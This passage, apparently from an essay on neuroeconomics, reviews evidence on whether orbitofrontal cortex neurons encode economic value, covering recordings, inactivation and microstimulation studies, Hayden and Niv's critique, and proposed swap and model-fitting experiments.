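Experiments on value began with recordings. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between juices. The activity of some cells varied with the value that the monkeys assigned to the juices, as estimated from their choices. Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, describe three groups of cells in such tasks. The activity of *offer value* cells varies with the value of one juice on offer, that of *chosen juice* cells with which juice the monkey takes, and that of *chosen value* cells with the value of the juice it takes. The offer value cells for juices A and B are the obvious candidates for V_A and V_B.

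A sceptic can reply that a cell might respond to sweetness or volume rather than value. In *Correction*, McDannald, Esber and colleagues (2014) amended their earlier paper to acknowledge what they call by far the most powerful argument against this objection. If a cell responds to both juices, one can compare how steeply its firing rises with the amount of each. Across sessions with different pairs of juices, the ratio of the two slopes rose and fell with the monkeys' exchange rate between them. A response to sweetness would have to follow the exchange rate by coincidence.

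The argument works only with cells that respond to both juices, such as chosen value cells. An offer value cell responds to only one juice. Within a session, the value of juice A rises with the number of drops, so an offer value cell for juice A could be either V_A in the value algorithm or the drop counter in the quantity rule, which compares amounts by looking up an exchange rate for each pair of juices.

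Silencing the area has given mixed results. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, used light to inactivate the corresponding area in mice, and the animals' choices between juices became erratic. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found no effect from inactivating the medial part of the area in rats, as they had found earlier for the lateral part. The inactivation did disrupt another task in the same rats, which indicates that the method worked. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, conclude that the area is unnecessary for simple choices based on values that an animal has directly experienced, and that it may instead represent how a task is structured.

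Neither kind of result shows whether the cells carry V_A. Choices could become erratic because the area supplies something else the decision needs, such as the identity of the juices. They could also stay consistent because other areas carry V_A too. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) lists value signals in the medial prefrontal cortex, the striatum and the thalamus, and notes that interfering with these regions also alters decisions.

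### Pushing values up with a current

In *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) tried to change the values themselves. Cells for juice A and cells for juice B lie intermixed in the orbitofrontal cortex, so an electrode can't excite one group without the other. They designed two experiments that avoid this difficulty.

In one, the monkeys saw the two offers one after the other. A current of at least 100 microamps during the first offer made them favour the second (29 sessions). The same current during the second offer made them favour the first (25 sessions) and made their choices more variable. The effects faded as the current was reduced to 50 and then 25 microamps. Ballesta and colleagues infer that the current disrupted the valuation of the offer on the screen and, during the second offer, the comparison as well. This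 intervention is again a disruption, but it is timed to a single step of the decision.

The other experiment used a weaker current of 50 microamps and relied on *range adaptation*. An offer value cell spreads its firing over whatever range of values the session contains, so each extra spike stands for more value when the range is wide. Suppose offers of A are worth 0 to 12, offers of B are worth 0 to 6, and both groups of cells use a range of 30 spikes a second. If the current adds 3 spikes a second to every cell, it should have these effects:

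| | Range of values | Spikes per unit of value | Value added by 3 spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice A | 0 to 12 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Juice B | 0 to 6 | 5 | 0.6 |

A gains more than B, so the monkey should choose A more often than before. In general, the current should shift choices toward whichever juice has the wider range of values.

The monkeys' choices shifted as predicted. Across 96 sessions, the correlation between the difference in ranges and the shift in preference was at least 0.34. A correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation between sessions, but it would rarely arise by chance (p below 0.001). A weak current might have made the monkeys fall back on the juice they usually chose, so Ballesta and colleagues separately analyzed 31 sessions in which choices were nearly even, and found a correlation of at least 0.45. They also ran 33 pairs of consecutive sessions with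 the same juices and electrode position but different ranges, and the bias usually moved with the ranges. The monkeys also responded faster under stimulation, as they ordinarily do when the offers are better.

The prediction depended on how the cells represent an offer, so the result shows much more than that the area matters. Ballesta and colleagues also argue that only offer value cells could have caused the bias, because chosen juice cells don't adapt to the range and chosen value cells adapt to the larger of the two ranges, whichever juice it belongs to. However, the current did not set the cells to a known state. It raised the values of both offers by unknown amounts, and the theory predicted only which juice would gain.

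The result also does not distinguish the value algorithm from the quantity rule. Suppose the cells count drops and adapt to the range of drops. Offers of A worth 0 to 12 are offers of 0 to 4 drops, so each drop adds 7.5 spikes, and 3 extra spikes amount to 0.4 of a drop. At an exchange rate of 3, this is worth 1.2 drops of B, the same as under the value algorithm. The two algorithms therefore predict the same bias in every session. Ballesta and colleagues showed that a graded signal about each offer affects the choice, but the signal need not be on a common scale.

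Later stimulation studies are similar in this respect. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta and colleagues, 2022) reports that a weak current can disrupt the comparison without altering the offer values, which suggests that the comparison also takes place in this area. *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* (2026) describes stimulation at 56 sites in another region. At some sites it made monkeys more likely to accept the first object they saw, and at others less likely, with the clearest effects for objects of medium value. Stimulation has the most effect when the decision is close, whether it alters a value, a comparison or a readiness to act.

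### The case against values in the brain

Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that brains may not compute economic values by default. An economic value, in their sense, is a single number for how much an item is worth, on a scale that covers all kinds of goods and does not depend on the alternatives. They accept that a brain can compute such numbers but doubt that it usually does, and they think neuroscientists have treated this hypothesis as an axiom.

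One of their reasons is that simpler procedures account for much of what people choose. Someone choosing between two flats can compare rents first, and sizes only if the rents are about equal, without giving either flat an overall score. In experiments where people have to uncover each piece of information, they tend to compare options one attribute at a time instead of finishing one option before starting the next.

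Animals can also learn what to do without learning what each action is worth. In an *actor-critic* system, one part estimates how well things are going overall, and another adjusts the tendency to take each action according to whether the result was better or worse than expected. If four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the tendencies may end up as 0, 0, 1 and 0. The system then chooses as well as possible, but nobody could work out from its tendencies how many drops each action yields.

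Hayden and Niv cite an experiment in which people learned which of two rewarding options was better and which of two punishing options was less bad. When participants later chose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one. If they had stored a value for each option, they should have chosen the rewarding one. A stored tendency to favour the better option in each pair explains the result.

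Hayden and Niv object to the recordings because many quantities rise and fall with value, including attention, vigour and surprise. In an early study of monkeys, cells responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv take this as a sign that the cells encode a preference, which is the result of a comparison and so can't be its input. They add that value can't be measured independently of choice, so it may be impossible to separate cells that encode value from cells that encode preference.

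Researchers who think the brain represents economic value can answer some of these objections. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex*, report that the representation of a juice's value stays the same when the other juice on offer changes. Where responses do depend on context, the cause may be range adaptation, in which neurons adjust their responses to the range of values on offer. Rustichini and colleagues found that changing this range leaves monkeys' preferences unchanged, so later stages of processing must correct for the adaptation. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) questions whether the brain uses a common currency, but it also describes a study in which activity in part of the same region tracked people's exchange rate between money and attractive faces. Hayden and Niv are aware of the stable responses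 but think most findings count against value representation.

The complaint about measurement seems less serious for causal abstraction than for recordings. Under causal abstraction, a variable counts as a value variable if it depends on one offer but not the other and determines the choice through a comparison. An experimenter can test for this without measuring worth separately. As in a network, the test would still not detect a relabelling of every value.

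Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If cells encode value, a new combination of two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice should produce the same response as one picture that promises 0.2 ml. But cells that encode volume would also pass this test. A better test would combine different juices. If juice A is worth three times as much per drop as juice B, one drop of A with three drops of B should produce the same response as two drops of A. Even this test would show only what information the cells carry.

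### A swap that would decide

A swap could settle much of the dispute over which algorithm the animal runs. Suppose a base trial offers 2 drops of juice A on the left and 5 of juice B on the right, and the animal normally goes left. The experimenter records the state of the cells for the left-hand offer in a source trial with juice C, worth 1.5 a drop, on the left, and copies that state into the base trial. The aim is to distinguish the value algorithm, the quantity rule, and a learned tendency to go left or right on each kind of trial.

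| Source: left, right | Value algorithm | Quantity rule | Learned tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of C, 1 of B | 3 against 5: right | 6 against 5: left | left, as in the source |
| 2 of C, 5 of B | 3 against 5: right | 6 against 5: left | right, as in the source |
| 4 of C, 8 of B | 6 against 5: left | 12 against 5: left | right, as in the source |

No two columns agree in all three rows. If the animal's choices are noisy, each entry instead predicts how often it will go left. After the first swap, for example, the value algorithm predicts that the animal will go left about as often as it does on ordinary trials with 1 drop of A against 5 of B.

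This design runs into a problem in monkeys, where each offer value cell tracks the value of a particular juice, whichever side it is offered on. If trials with juice A alternate with trials with juice C, separate cells may track the two juices, leaving no common set of cells whose activity can be copied between trials. The experimenter could record a value of 3 from the cells for C and set the cells for A to their own pattern for 3, but she would then be supplying the exchange rate between the juices that the test is supposed to find in the brain.

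Two findings suggest ways around this. Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016), in *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions*, found that when the juices change between blocks of trials, the same cells become associated with the new juices. A cell that followed A in one block may follow C in the next, so an experimenter could copy its activity directly. She would also have to keep the range of values the same in both blocks, because the same number of spikes can stand for different values. If 30 spikes are spread over values from 0 to 12, 7.5 spikes stand for a value of 3, but in a block with values from 0 to 6 they stand for 1.5.

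The test may be easier to run on mice. Kuwabara and colleagues report that mice have the same groups of cells, but that these cells represent offers by position. A cell for the left-hand offer should then follow whichever juice is on the left, as assumed in the table. Researchers can also use light to control chosen cells in mice, as Vinograd and colleagues did.

Experimenters would still have to suppress the natural response to the offer on the screen. As in a network, they would also have to check that the copied state doesn't reveal which juice was offered. This is a risk because Hayden and Niv point to evidence that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex can reflect the identity of an outcome rather than its value.

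### Maps between models and brains

Any such swap relies on a map that defines which pattern of firing counts as V_A = 3. Neuroscientists usually relate a model to a brain by linear regression, predicting each cell's activity from a weighted sum of the model's variables. A good fit indicates that the activity follows those variables. But the regression maps the model to the brain, which is the opposite direction from the function τ in the definition of implementation. The regression also leaves part of each cell's activity unexplained. Most cells in the frontal cortex respond to several things at once, so replacing a cell's activity with the value the regression predicts for V_A = 3 would erase any other information the cell carries.

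More flexible maps would improve the fit, but the map itself might then perform the computation credited to the algorithm, as in the theorem on arbitrary invertible maps. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins propose deciding which maps to allow by comparing individual animals. No two monkeys have matching cells, so predicting one monkey's neural activity from another's already requires some kind of map. Under their proposal, a model of the monkey brain should have to match a monkey's brain under that same kind of map.

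This standard has an advantage over requiring linear maps, because it rests on a fact about brains that researchers can measure. But it assumes that the individuals run the same algorithm. Suppose one monkey computes values and another counts drops. For juice A alone, multiplying the second monkey's variable by 3 gives the first's, so even a strict class of linear maps would treat the two as equivalent. A comparison between species may need looser maps, because it has to relate cells that represent a juice in monkeys to cells that represent a side in mice. Researchers can use the standard to rule out extravagant maps, but they still need to do the swap.

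### Testing a model of the circuit instead

If a swap in tissue is too difficult, researchers could fit an artificial network to the recordings and run the swaps on that. They would have complete access to the network and could start it from the same state every time. To conclude that the tissue implements the algorithm, they would need to show that the network implements it and that the network responds to interventions as the tissue does. Ordinary recordings can support the second claim only weakly, because models that fit the same observations can disagree about interventions.

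Some fitted models have passed a test of this kind. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* describes an experiment in which researchers briefly inhibited hypothalamic cells in female mice with light. They fitted a model to the cells' activity, leaving out the data from each period of inhibition and the 20 seconds after it. The model predicted the path the activity took once the light was off. Vinograd and colleagues gave their fitted model the same pulses as the mice, and its activity built up along the slow dimension much as the real activity had.

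These successes support using the models for similar pulses. They give less reason to trust a model about a swap that puts the cells into an unfamiliar state, or about the details of how the circuit works. When Vinograd and colleagues simulated individual cells, they reproduced the slow decay with sparse connections (8–12% of the possible ones) and signals that last about 20 seconds. Their stimulation experiments had suggested a density of about 36%, and the simulation also reproduced the decay at that density once they added fast inhibition. They therefore could not identify the circuit from the decay alone.

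A simulation can also show that a mechanism is possible without showing that a brain uses it. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) says that part of the evidence for value in the orbitofrontal cortex is that the kinds of cells found there are enough to produce value-based decisions, citing, among other works, a computational model by Rustichini and Padoa-Schioppa. The model shows that such cells could make a choice, but a network built around the quantity rule could presumably make the same choices.

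Fitted models may be most useful for planning the experiment. A researcher could fit one network that compares values and another that looks up exchange rates, then search the light pulses her equipment can deliver for the one on which the networks' predictions differ most. Khanzadeh and colleagues used this procedure to choose between candidate algorithms for digit networks, and she could use it to choose which of the many possible pulses to try in the animal.
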